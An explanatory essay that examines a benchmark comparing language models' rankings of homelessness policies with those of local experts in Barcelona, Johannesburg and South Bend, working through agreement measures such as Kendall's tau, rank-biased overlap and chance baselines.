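# Do language models' policy preferences track the judgment of experts who use local context?

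## The question and the homelessness study that raised it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can write text and answer questions in ordinary language. Policymakers can use them to search citizens' views and parliamentary debates, compare existing policies, find patterns across more documents than a team could read, and write first drafts. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) rates drafting as perhaps the task the models now do best.

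Someone who recommends a policy has to weigh goods that compete for the same money, such as safety and independence, and usually has to know something about the place where the money will be spent. Researchers have therefore given the same policy choices to language models and to domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the policy field, and counted how often the two agree. The hardest comparison is with local experts, who also know the city in question. In a 2025 study of homelessness policy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model picked the same best option as local experts about half the time. It isn't obvious how to interpret that rate of agreement.

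### A dilemma from Barcelona

Barcelona has 24 million euros to spend from NextGenerationEU, the European Union's pandemic recovery fund, and the money must go on urgent housing innovation. Habitat Digne BCN, a non-profit organisation, has to recommend one use for it before City Hall freezes the allocation. Municipal elections are a year away. That is the situation in one of the study's test scenarios, and it comes with four options:

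1. Put all the money into 92 more container homes on city land at Plaça de les Glòries, under an experimental programme with the name APROP. Each home has 30 square metres, a bathroom and a kitchenette. Rough sleepers with chronic illnesses go first, and social workers support them on site for up to five years.
2. Spend two-thirds on existing flats in neighbouring towns such as Santa Coloma and Sant Adrià, and house people there permanently with individual support, an approach that goes by the name of Housing First. The rest guarantees rents for private landlords.
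3. Issue 600 temporary rent vouchers, pegged to 40% of the median rent, together with job coaching.
4. Buy the contested land at Glòries for a trust that residents lead, with 50 permanent cooperative flats, urban farms and cultural studios.

Policy preference here means how a person or model ranks a fixed set of options like these when asked what to do.

Much of what bears on that order is particular to Barcelona. Some of it is in the text of the scenario, such as neighbourhood groups' fear that another container block would speed up gentrification and erase the last community gardens on the old ring-road site. A person would have to know other things already. The container plan works out at about 260,000 euros a home, and someone who has worked in Barcelona housing would have a view on whether that is a sensible price. The voucher plan works only if private landlords have flats to let. All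 of this is local context: the facts, constraints, history and meanings particular to a place that bear on which policy is best there.

Suppose that a local expert and a model both choose the container homes. The expert chooses them because she has heard that investors are buying up the flats in Santa Coloma, which means Housing First would take years. The model chooses them because it always chooses whatever gets people out of immediate danger soonest. If the investors pulled out, the expert would switch to Housing First, but the model would still choose the container homes.

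A model's preferences track an expert's if they change in the same way as the expert's when circumstances change. Agreement in one case is weak evidence of tracking, and agreement in many cases can be weak evidence too. An expert who decides every case on local grounds may still find that the safest option is best in five cases out of ten. A model that always picks the safest option will match her in half the cases without using any facts about the city. To test whether a model tracks an expert, a researcher has to change one fact, keep the rest of the dilemma the same, and ask both of them again.

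### How the benchmark works

The Barcelona dilemma comes from *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, for comparing models with experts on homelessness policy. The five authors work at the United Nations University Institute in Macau and at IBM Research. They released the study on 4 September 2025 and a revision on 28 January 2026. The revision includes rankings from additional experts and different agreement figures. They first reported "promising potential" for language models in social policymaking, but in the revised abstract they call their analysis exploratory and put the variation between models and local experts ahead of the possible benefits.

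They based the benchmark on the capability approach, a theory of human development that the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worked out. A capability is something a person has a real opportunity to do or be, and the theory judges a society by those opportunities instead of by income or goods alone. Nussbaum lists ten central ones:

- life, in the sense of living to a normal age
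- bodily health, which includes adequate food and shelter
- bodily integrity: moving about freely and being safe from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions, including attachments to other people
- practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and planning one's own
- affiliation: living with others, with dignity and without humiliation
- living with concern for other species
- play
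- control over one's environment, both through political participation and through property and work

On this view, homelessness takes away much more than shelter. Someone in a hostel can be warm and fed and still have no say over their day and little standing with the neighbours. *Agent-Based Modeling Meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) had already brought the theory into simulations of homelessness policy, and Curto also co-wrote the benchmark. The approach has supporters among people who study services too. Giraudier, Poulain and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *The Capabilities Approach to Homelessness* and concluded that the approach would help services fit the people who use them, but that it would take a significant transformation in how the housing crisis is managed, with the active participation of the people involved.

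The benchmark has 170 scenarios, each with four policy options. Of these, 160 are local scenarios, with forty each set in Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana. The other ten are universal scenarios, which are not set in any particular place. In each one, a non-profit organisation faces a dilemma, such as whether to put medical outreach ahead of job training.

The researchers wrote one Barcelona scenario by hand, in consultation with domain experts, and GPT-4.1 wrote the rest using it as a template. The researchers gave the model a description of the project, the list of ten capabilities and examples of what they wanted, and told it to "think like a local expert who has studied homelessness for many years". Each scenario had to be based on a documented situation or a plausible invented one, with at least 80 words of background and four clearly different options of at least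 35 words each. The model also had to tag each option with the capability or capabilities it mainly restores.

The list's influence is easy to see in the fourth Barcelona option, where the land trust comes with pollinator gardens and arts therapy workshops. A real non-profit might well propose these, but they also look like an attempt to cover *other species* and *senses, imagination and thought*.

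The researchers then removed duplicates, corrected factual errors and had the model rewrite incomplete scenarios. They also checked that no capability appeared much more often than the others among the options. If most options had been about health, later comparisons would have made a judge with no particular preference for health seem to favour it.

To get human rankings, the researchers recruited practitioners and scholars from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend who work closely with local non-profits, but they had nobody for Macau. Each expert received ten of the forty scenarios for their own city plus the ten universal ones, and ranked the four options in each from 1 to 4. The researchers told the experts that there was no single correct answer and asked them to draw on their knowledge of the subject and the place, and on their ethical views. Human rankings therefore exist for at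 most 40 of the 170 scenarios, thirty local and ten universal. The remaining 130 serve only to compare models with one another.

Le Coz and colleagues tested six models, which they list in order of increasing size: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. They used one prompt to have each model recommend a single policy and another to have it rank all four. Both prompts began with an instruction to act as an expert policymaker and included a request for a short justification.

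The prompt for the two GPT models gave them extra guidance, taking them through a summary of the dilemma, the capabilities each policy restores, and the pros and cons before they ranked the policies. This makes the comparison between GPT-4.1 and the experts slightly uneven, because the experts' instructions let them use any ethical considerations they liked. A model that has just listed the capabilities at stake may rank the policies differently from one that answers straight away.

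The benchmark wasn't built to test tracking in the strict sense. Its local and universal scenarios are different dilemmas, so agreement could differ between them because of the place or the choice of dilemmas. The closest test is a variant of the prompt that names the city and asks the model to take it into account.

### Two measures of agreement

Top-choice agreement is the share of scenarios in which two judges put the same option first. With four options, a judge who picked at random would agree with another judge in 25% of scenarios on average.

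The other measure, Kendall's tau, takes in the whole ranking. It works by comparing options two at a time. Suppose that in the Barcelona case the expert's order is flats, containers, vouchers, land trust, and the model's order is flats, land trust, vouchers, containers. Four options make six pairs. Both judges put the flats above each of the other three options, so they agree on three pairs. They disagree on the rest: the expert has containers above vouchers, containers above the land trust and vouchers above the land trust, and the model has every one of those the other way round. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the number of pairs:

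tau = (3 − 3) / 6 = 0

So two judges can have the same favourite and still have a tau of 0. If they had differed only in the order of the bottom two options, they would have agreed on five of the six pairs, and tau would have been (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for completely reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones.

Le Coz and colleagues report a Kendall tau correlation, although they call it a "normalized Kendall tau distance". Identical rankings score 1 on their measure, whereas the distance between them would be 0. A reader who took "distance" literally would think a tau of 0.10 meant near-perfect agreement, when it means almost none.

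Tau reflects how many pairs of options two judges order the same way. Ten scenarios with four options each contain 60 pairs. An average tau of 0.20 over those scenarios means that the judges ordered 36 pairs the same way and 24 differently. An average of 0.10 means that they agreed on 33 pairs. By chance, they would agree on about 30.

### GPT-4.1 and the local experts

The study's fullest comparison with experts is for GPT-4.1. The first version has one expert per city and tabulates figures only for Johannesburg and South Bend. For the revision, the researchers added a second expert's rankings of the local scenarios, and the revised figures below are averages over the two experts in each city.

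| Version | Scenarios | Judges | Top-choice agreement | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Johannesburg | GPT-4.1 and one local expert | 50% | 0.20 |
| September 2025 | South Bend | GPT-4.1 and one local expert | 60% | 0.10 |
| September 2025 | Universal | GPT-4.1 and the Johannesburg expert | 20% | 0.13 |
| September 2025 | Universal | GPT-4.1 and the South Bend expert | 60% | 0.33 |
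| September 2025 | Universal | The two experts with each other | 40% | 0.07 |
| January 2026 | Barcelona | GPT-4.1 and two local experts (average) | 50% | 0.32 |
| January 2026 | Johannesburg | GPT-4.1 and two local experts (average) | 55% | 0.28 |
| January 2026 | South Bend | GPT-4.1 and two local experts (average) | 50% | 0.22 |

Each percentage in the first version is based on ten scenarios, so Johannesburg's 50% and South Bend's 60% differ by only one scenario. Chance could explain the result in any one row. A judge who picked at random would match an expert on five or more scenarios out of ten about 8% of the time, and on six or more about 2% of the time. Random rankings would produce an average tau of 0.20 or higher roughly one time in ten, and 0.10 or higher nearly three times in ten. So South Bend's top-choice agreement looks real, but its tau could easily be due to chance. Le Coz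 and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign of different priorities.

The revised figures give firmer evidence when taken together. Across the thirty local scenarios, the average tau is about 0.27, roughly three standard errors above the zero expected if GPT-4.1's rankings were unrelated to the experts'. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees to some extent with people who know these cities, ordering roughly 64% of pairs as they do. Much of this agreement could still reflect general views about homelessness. Most people who think about the issue, wherever they live, would probably rank some kinds of option above others, and a model could learn that from its training text without knowing much about Johannesburg.

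In the first version of the paper, Le Coz and colleagues reported that the models' top choices agreed moderately more with the two experts in the Global North, in Barcelona and South Bend, than with the one in Johannesburg. That would be an important finding, since a model trained on more text about rich countries might be expected to advise them better. But in the second version, which has a second expert in each city, the pattern disappears for GPT-4.1, whose top-choice agreement is 55% in Johannesburg and 50% in each of the other two cities. The ranking figures still put Barcelona first, but they range only from 0.32 down to 0.22, a gap that chance could easily produce with ten scenarios.

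Inter-expert agreement, meaning how much experts agree with one another on the same scenarios, was low for the universal scenarios. The Johannesburg and South Bend experts chose the same best policy in four cases out of ten and ranked 32 of the 60 policy pairs in the same order. GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert more than the Johannesburg expert did. Le Coz and colleagues suspect that the experts imagined their own context where the scenarios gave none. If they're right, the low agreement is weak evidence of how much two experts who know the same city would agree, so the second experts in the revision are especially useful.

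### What the design leaves out

Two experts per city is still very few. If a charity manager and an academic in the same city disagreed about policing or private landlords, we couldn't tell whose view was unusual. The experts were also a narrow group, since all of them work closely with non-profits. City treasurers and police commanders have local knowledge too, as do people who have slept rough in Barcelona, whose participation is central to the capability approach as Giraudier and colleagues describe it.

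The tests ran only in English, which, as the paper acknowledges, isn't the most widely spoken language in every city studied. This matters for local context because people in Barcelona, for example, argue about housing mostly in Catalan and Spanish, and some of what a policy means there may be lost in translation. A model might also recall different facts about the city when asked in Catalan. The study doesn't show how large the effect of language would be.

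The experts and the models also all had to rank the same four options, so an expert who thought all four were poor had no way to propose a fifth. A good part of professional judgment is recognizing when the options offered are the wrong ones, and this format can't record that for either the experts or the models.

### The charge of circularity

GPT-4.1 wrote nearly all the scenarios and was then tested on them, so the researchers may have been measuring how much the model favors its own work. Models do show this preference. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) describes an experiment in which several language models wrote policy recommendations and language models then graded them. The graders based on GPT-4 and on models from the company Cohere gave higher scores to their own outputs.

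Le Coz and colleagues added a passage to the revised version arguing that their evaluation is not circular. The study's design supports much of that argument. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, but its choices were compared with rankings by people who had no part in those choices and could put its four options in any order. A bias towards its own prose shouldn't favour any particular option either, because it wrote all four. The graders in the other experiment were choosing between their own work and a rival's, so such a bias could affect their choices.

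In the first version of the study, most pairs of models picked the same policy around 70% to 80% of the time, with the small Granite model as the exception. If authorship were driving GPT-4.1's choices, models that had not written the scenarios ought to have chosen quite differently from it. This evidence is indirect and inconclusive, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share the same preferences, but it makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1's agreement figures are an accident of its having written the scenarios.

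The objection still holds in a subtler form, because GPT-4.1 could only write into a scenario what it already knew, or could plausibly make up, about Johannesburg or South Bend. Quality control could catch a false statement about a city, but it would have had much more trouble catching the omission of a true one, such as a feud between two shelters or a street that homeless people avoid for reasons nobody has written down. Because a model lacks such local knowledge, a test it writes has no questions about these facts. They can affect the results only through the answers of a local expert who knows them, where they will show up as disagreement with no visible cause.

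The same applies to the policy options. A model that writes four policies for Johannesburg will tend to write ones it would rate as reasonable, and may leave out policies that are common in Johannesburg but rare in its training text. This leaves less room for disagreement and probably makes the model's preferences look somewhat closer to the experts' than they would on dilemmas the experts had written.

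The reply rebuts the charge that the scores are rigged, but it gives much less support to the idea that the benchmark tests local knowledge. If experts in each city wrote a share of the scenarios, the researchers could check whether agreement fell on those, which would do much to settle whether the benchmark tests local knowledge.

### The age of the models

All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The GPT-4.1 figures describe one early-2025 model under one prompt, so they can't be generalized to all language models. No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on newer models, but related research has continued. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) deals with triage in homeless services, which means ranking who gets help first.

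A newer model might well agree more with the experts, since it is likely to know more about all four cities and reason better about what it reads. That would help where GPT-4.1 disagreed with an expert because it had missed or misjudged a fact. It would do little where they had the same facts but different priorities, and the agreement figures alone don't distinguish the two cases.

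## Agreeing on the best option without sharing a ranking

When researchers report that a model agrees with an expert, they could mean that the two make the same first choice, rank all the options in the same order, or have the same priorities. Priorities here are the weights a judge gives to different goods, such as safety and belonging, and they help determine the ranking. A model and an expert can make the same first choice but rank the other options differently, and even if their full rankings match, their priorities may differ.

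Shared priorities would be the most valuable finding, because a model that weighed considerations the way an expert does might give good advice on dilemmas nobody had tested. Top-choice agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of shared priorities.

### Four options and two sets of weights

Suppose a non-profit has four options, and a model and an expert agree on all the facts about them. Both give each option the same scores out of 10 for how safe it would keep people and how much it would help them belong somewhere. They differ only in how much weight they give each score.

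| Option | Safety | Belonging | Model's total | Expert's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Supported flats | 9 | 7 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| B. Guarded shelter | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| C. Peer-run day centre | 3 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| D. Rent vouchers | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The model weights safety at 0.8 and belonging at 0.2, so its total for the flats (A) is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7 = 8.6. The expert's weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The model ranks the options A, B, D, C, and the expert ranks them A, C, D, B. They agree on the three pairs that include the flats and disagree on the other three, so Kendall's tau is 0.

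A study that recorded only first choices would count this as full agreement. But if the flats turned out to be unaffordable, the model would recommend the shelter, which the expert ranked last, and the expert would recommend the day centre, which the model ranked last.

The flats win because they do well on both counts. They come first for any judge who gives safety a weight above one-seventh, so we learn very little about a judge's weights from knowing only that the judge chose the flats. On a benchmark with many options like this, people who want quite different things would often agree on the top choice. The options in the homelessness benchmark are meant to be clearly different, but its design doesn't rule out one that does well on every count.

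### The same ranking from different weights

A full ranking narrows the weights down further but still leaves a wide range. The order A, B, D, C appears only when safety has a weight above two-thirds. An expert who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and a model that gives it 0.9 both produce this order, so their tau is 1.

Now suppose the non-profit hears of repeated assaults near the site of the flats, and both judges cut the flats' safety score from 9 to 6. The expert's total for the flats falls from 8.4 to 6.3, still above the shelter's 5.9. The model's total falls from 8.8 to 6.1, below the shelter's 7.3, so the model switches to the shelter. Their rankings were identical before this change, so even a perfect tau doesn't prove that a model tracks an expert.

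Two judges can also have the same priorities but different rankings if they have different information about the options. Suppose the expert and the model both use the original weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but only the expert knows that a gang controls the shelter at night. She scores its safety at 3 instead of 8, and it drops from second place to last. Tau between her ranking and the model's is now 0.33. A low tau can therefore result from local knowledge as well as from a difference in values.

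### The same problem in reward learning

Computer scientists meet this problem when they try to work out what a person or machine wants by observing what it does. They represent those wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each possible outcome. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even an unlimited supply of such data often reveals only part of the reward function. If two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, no number of demonstrations of it will tell them apart. In the homelessness example, a researcher could ask for a first choice among the same four options a thousand times and still not know whether safety's weight was 0.3 or 0.8.

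By Skalse and colleagues' test, the ambiguity matters only if the reward functions that fit the data would give different answers for the observer's purpose. Every weight that fits gives the flats, so the ambiguity is harmless when choosing among the same four options again. It does matter when predicting the judge's choice once the flats have gone, because the weights that fit no longer all give the same answer.

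Skalse and Abate (2024) draw a related distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A wrong account of someone's preferences can be good enough for a program that only has to copy that person's behaviour, provided the copying works, but not for a researcher who wants to understand the person's motives.

The problem gets worse when circumstances change. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of data, a reward function can fit all the data from one environment and imply almost anything in another where the same actions have different results. Their theorem is about sequences of decisions and a very flexible class of reward functions, so it applies to one-off policy rankings only by analogy. The uncertainty is much smaller when there are only two goods to weigh. Still, the analogy is a reason to be careful about using scores from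 one set of dilemmas to predict a model's advice on another.

Their paper also points to ways of learning more. One is to combine data from several environments, which for policy rankings would mean changing the facts and asking again. Another is to look at mistakes. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options, whereas someone who slips more often when two options are close also reveals how far apart they are. In a standard model of such slips, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

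P(x over y) = e^(βx) / (e^(βx) + e^(βy))

where *x* and *y* stand for the options' scores and β for how consistent the judge is. Take the expert and the model with safety weights of 0.7 and 0.9, whose rankings were identical. The expert scores the vouchers at 4.7 and the day centre at 4.5. With β at 1, she would choose the vouchers about 55% of the time. The model scores them at 4.9 and 3.5, and would choose the vouchers about 80% of the time. Repeated questions could therefore separate two judges whom a single ranking could not.

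This works only if people's mistakes follow the formula, and they probably don't follow it closely. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect any model of human choice to be free of error. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about programs that infer both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into choices. If such a program learns from only one stream of behaviour and selects the simplest joint explanation, some of the solutions open to it will be badly wrong. A researcher who has only an expert's rankings faces a similar problem. The same ranking could come from the expert's priorities, her beliefs about the city or a lapse of attention, and the researcher would have to ask the expert about these separately.

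### What tau should follow from a shared first choice

Two judges with the same favourite agree on every pair that includes it, so top-choice agreement contributes to tau. Before interpreting a low tau, it helps to know what tau the top choices would produce by themselves.

With four options, a shared first choice settles three of the six pairs in favour of agreement. If the judges order the other options at random, the remaining three pairs cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 3/6, or 0.5. Now suppose that the model puts A first and the expert puts B first. They are bound to disagree about A and B. The other five pairs cancel out on average, so the expected tau is −1/6. If the judges share a first choice in a proportion *p* of scenarios, then

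expected tau = p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × (−1/6) = (4p − 1) / 6

This correctly gives 0 at the chance rate of 25%, but it would give only 0.5 even if the judges had the same favourite in every scenario.

GPT-4.1 and the first South Bend expert agreed on the top choice 60% of the time, which predicts a tau of 0.23, but the observed tau was 0.10. Le Coz and colleagues took this gap as a sign of different priorities.

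That reading could be right, but the gap is only about four pairs of policies out of 60. The predicted figure is an average. If everything below the first choice were random, the result from ten scenarios would typically differ from that average by about 0.11, so a difference of 0.13 is unremarkable. A tau of 0.10 or lower would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the policy GPT-4.1 recommended was the one it ranked first. The two tasks had separate prompts, so this may not be true in every scenario. If it isn't, the two measures would be less closely linked, and a gap between them would be even less surprising.

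In the revised version, the two South Bend experts averaged 50% top-choice agreement and a tau of 0.22. If the first expert's results didn't change between versions, the second expert must have had 40% agreement and a tau of about 0.34. That assumption is plausible because the first expert's figures for the universal scenarios are identical in both versions, but the paper doesn't confirm it for the local scenarios.

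Agreement of 40% predicts a tau of only 0.10, so the second expert shows the opposite pattern, with less agreement on the best policy and much more on the rest. Anyone who attributed the first expert's figures to divergent priorities would need a different explanation for the second's. The two experts may have different priorities, and the extent of agreement between experts limits what any model can achieve. But the average of their results is close to the 0.17 that their top choices predict, which leaves little to explain.

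Across all three cities in the revised version, the top choices predict an average tau of 0.18, but the actual average is 0.27. GPT-4.1 may therefore agree with the experts about the lower-ranked policies slightly more than its top choices would suggest. The difference is 1.4 to 2 standard errors, depending on how similar the experts' rankings are within each city, so it's suggestive at best.

General opinion about which policies are good could also explain the agreement. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares models' choices between pairs of Chilean policy proposals with those of ordinary adults. Across one set of test conditions, the models matched between 53% and 61% of the human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple predictor that used only each proposal's general popularity did better. The homelessness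 study has too few experts to fit such a predictor, but this would be a good test in a larger study. If popularity alone predicted local experts' choices as well as a model did, the model's score would not be evidence of local judgment.

The formula also matters for Le Coz and colleagues' conclusion about how much the models agree with one another. Tau between the models' full rankings ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, and their written justifications scored from 0.71 to 0.84 for similarity in meaning. The researchers infer that the models agree most in their justifications, less in their first choices and least in their rankings.

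These numbers aren't on the same scale. Top-choice agreement of 70% to 80%, which is typical between models, predicts a tau between 0.30 and 0.37, and most of the reported range is above that. Two models with a tau of 0.65 order more than 80% of policy pairs the same way. Two short justifications for different policies would probably score as fairly similar if they were about the same housing dilemma. The models may well have different priorities, but a tau below the top-choice percentage isn't evidence that they do.

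### Giving more weight to the top

Kendall's tau counts a disagreement over third and fourth place the same as one over first and second. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), a paper on an unrelated machine learning problem, uses rank-biased overlap instead because its method uses only the best-ranked items, so mistakes at the top matter more. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) notes that this measure is common in comparisons of search engines because most people look only at the first few results.

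The measure is based on a hypothetical reader who goes down two ranked lists together and continues past each position with probability *p*. At each depth, it takes the share of items that the two lists have in common so far. It then averages those shares, with more weight on the depths the reader is more likely to reach. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes a reader with a high *p* as "patient". With four options and *p* at one-half, the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

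The original model ranked the options A, B, D, C, and the expert ranked them A, C, D, B. Both put A first, so the overlap at depth one is 1. Their top two share one option out of two, their top three share two out of three, and their top four are the same. The weighted average of these overlaps is 0.82, although the tau between the two rankings is 0.

This is less impressive than it looks, because both judges rank the same four options and their lists must overlap further down. Random rankings would score 0.43 on average, and anyone who uses the measure on short lists needs to report that baseline too.

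The economists Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, compare preferences by the choices they would lead to on different menus. A menu is any set of two or more options that somebody might face. In their example with five options, swapping the top two changes the choice on eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it on only one.

Four options make eleven menus. The table below gives all these measures for two pairs of rankings. In the first pair, the original model and expert rank the same option first but the other three in opposite orders. In the second, two judges differ only over which of the top two options should come first.

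| Measure | A, B, D, C and A, C, D, B | A, B, D, C and B, A, D, C |
|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | Yes | No |
| Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.67 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 1/2) | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Menus with the same choice | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Top-choice agreement and rank-biased overlap are higher for the judges who share a favourite, tau is higher for the judges who swap the top two, and counting menus gives both the same score. None of these measures is right for every purpose.

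Only the first choice matters if all four options are available, the city will adopt exactly one, and nobody will use the results for anything else. Nishimura and Ok give the example of two Trump supporters in the 2020 US election who disagreed about the minor candidates but cast the same vote. The Barcelona non-profit that has to recommend one use of the recovery money is in nearly the same position, as long as its recommendation doesn't fall through.

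Lower rankings matter when the favourite might drop out, when there is money for more than one policy, or when the decision procedure counts them. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes simulated referendums in which language models cast ranked votes on 27 transport policies. In one setting, a single policy was certain to win when OpenAI's GPT-4o voted. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5, that policy's chance of winning fell to 40%, and a policy with a lower sales tax became one of the winners. The two models' first choices were still similar on average, although Claude's rankings varied more.

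A researcher who wants to infer priorities also needs the lower ranks, since they contain most of the information about weights. Reporting several measures separately takes little extra work. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which trains models to reproduce people's rankings, reports top-choice accuracy, tau and the share of rankings that match exactly. With four options, random rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time.

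### A ranking of climate policies

A longer list of options makes it easier to see where agreement stops. For *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model than GPT-4.1, to score thirteen local climate and sustainability policies from 1 to 10 on eleven criteria. Nine of the criteria concerned quality of life, such as health, convenience and community. The other two were cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The researchers turned the scores into a ranking with TOPSIS, a method that ranks a policy higher the closer it is to an imaginary policy with the best score on every criterion and the further it is from one with the worst.

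For comparison, members of the research team scored policies from 0 to 5 on the nine quality-of-life criteria, discussed their scores and averaged them. The paper describes these assessors, mostly students with a few faculty, as well-informed but not expert. The researchers combined nine decision methods, including TOPSIS, into one human ranking.

Eleven policies appear in both rankings. The same four come out on top:

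- Complete Streets, which means designing roads for everyone who uses them
- Safe Streets, which includes safe routes to school
- support for personal transport such as electric cars and bikes
- nature-based measures such as wetlands that absorb storm water

If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of them sharing the same top four policies would be 1 in 330. Bina and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is in "rough agreement" with the assessors and could provide a starting point for public deliberation.

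Tau over all eleven policies is 0.56, nearly all of it because GPT-4 and the assessors rank the same four policies above the rest. Among the other seven, they order ten pairs the same way and eleven differently, for a tau of about −0.05. A city with money for four policies would therefore choose the same ones from either ranking. With money for six, it would add energy efficiency in buildings and resilience hubs (community sites for use in emergencies) if it followed GPT-4's ranking, or food rescue and green roofs if it followed the assessors'.

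GPT-4 ranks Complete Streets first and the assessors rank Safe Streets first, but the two policies are almost tied in the assessors' ranking, with totals of 158.00 and 158.21. When the researchers used TOPSIS alone on the assessors' scores, Complete Streets also came first. A study that compared only first choices would record a disagreement and miss how close the two policies were.

GPT-4's two extra criteria don't explain the disagreement lower in the rankings, since ranking its scores on the nine shared criteria alone leaves both values of tau unchanged. Different priorities don't explain it well either. The paper uses equal weights for GPT-4's scores and mentions no other weights for the assessors' scores under TOPSIS. Yet with TOPSIS on both sides, tau among the lower seven policies falls to −0.43, although with so few policies that could still be chance.

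The difference must then lie in the scores. GPT-4 gave energy efficiency programmes 8 out of 10 for strengthening the community, for example, while the assessors gave them 1 out of 5. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since the assessors could give 0 to a policy irrelevant to a criterion, while GPT-4's scale started at 1. The rest looks like disagreement about what the policies would do.

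## When experts disagree with one another

Experts on homelessness disagree about policies too. In the revised study, the two South Bend experts ranked the same policy first in only two of their ten local scenarios, while GPT-4.1's first choice matched theirs 50% of the time on average. Le Coz and colleagues write that the model "outperformed" the experts' consensus.

GPT-4.1 may give the answer that most people in the field would give, while each of the two South Bend experts departs from that answer in some scenarios for reasons the other doesn't share. This could make GPT-4.1 seem to understand the experts better than they understand each other, even if it doesn't.

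Whether that makes the model a good stand-in depends on whether "expert judgment" means the views experts share or one expert's whole view. A team that wants thousands of documents sorted consistently needs the shared views. A charity that hires an adviser is often paying for the views her colleagues don't share, because she has noticed things they haven't.

### How a model can match both experts better than they match each other

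Suppose policy A is the field's standard recommendation in each of ten scenarios. The model always picks A. Each expert picks A in five scenarios and something else in the other five.

| Scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Expert 1 | A | A | A | A | A | B | C | D | B | D |
| Expert 2 | A | A | B | C | D | A | A | A | C | B |

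The model matches each expert in five of the ten scenarios, but the experts match each other only in scenarios 1 and 2. These rates, 50% and 20%, are the same as the South Bend figures, even though the model has no information about South Bend. In scenario 6, expert 1 may have rejected A because she knows that the landlord often evicts people, which expert 2 hasn't heard. If so, the model's score includes a match with the less informed expert.

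The example doesn't depend on a particular arrangement of answers. Suppose each expert independently gives the standard answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the other three options at random. Both will give the standard answer in 25% of scenarios and agree on another option in about 8% (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3). So two experts who each match the model 50% of the time should match each other only about 33% of the time. South Bend's 20% is lower still, but with ten scenarios, two or fewer matches would happen about 30% of the time.

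These results don't rule out local insight in GPT-4.1. A model that had all the information both experts had, and agreed with whichever was right, could produce the same figures. But the figures are no better evidence for that explanation than for the more mundane one.

GPT-4.1's lead also shrinks when whole rankings are compared. The South Bend experts have a tau of 0.17 with each other, which means that they ordered 35 of 60 pairs of policies the same way. GPT-4.1's average tau with them is 0.22, equivalent to between 36 and 37 pairs. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the model "frequently meets or exceeds" agreement between experts. It does so for first choices in all three cities, but for rankings it is slightly ahead in Barcelona and South Bend and well behind in Johannesburg. Averaged over the cities, GPT-4.1 scores 52% on first choices to the experts' 40%, but is marginally behind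 on rankings, at 0.27 to 0.30.

Experts from the same city seem to rank policies more alike than experts from different cities. On the universal scenarios in the revised study, three experts, one from each city, had an average top-choice agreement of 33% and a tau of only 0.07. Le Coz and colleagues attribute this to the importance of local context, and the average same-city tau of 0.30 is consistent with that. Experts from the same city can still disagree, as those in South Bend did.

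### The floor and the ceiling

Guessing gives 25% top-choice agreement on average, and averaging over two experts makes a score well above that harder to reach by luck. Given where the two South Bend experts agreed and disagreed, a random judge would get ten or more matches out of twenty only about 1% of the time. The equivalent figures for GPT-4.1's results are about 1% in Johannesburg and 3% in Barcelona. GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts is therefore probably not due to luck, whereas the South Bend experts' agreement with each other on first choices is no better than chance.

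Disagreement between experts also limits how high a model can score, because a model can match only one of two experts who have different favourites. In South Bend the experts had different favourites in eight of the ten scenarios, so a model could score at most one match in each of those eight and two in each of the other two, for a total of twelve out of twenty, or 60%. GPT-4.1 scored ten, so in eight or nine of the ten scenarios it must have chosen a policy that at least one expert put first. In Barcelona and Johannesburg, where the experts shared a favourite in half the scenarios, the limit was 75%.

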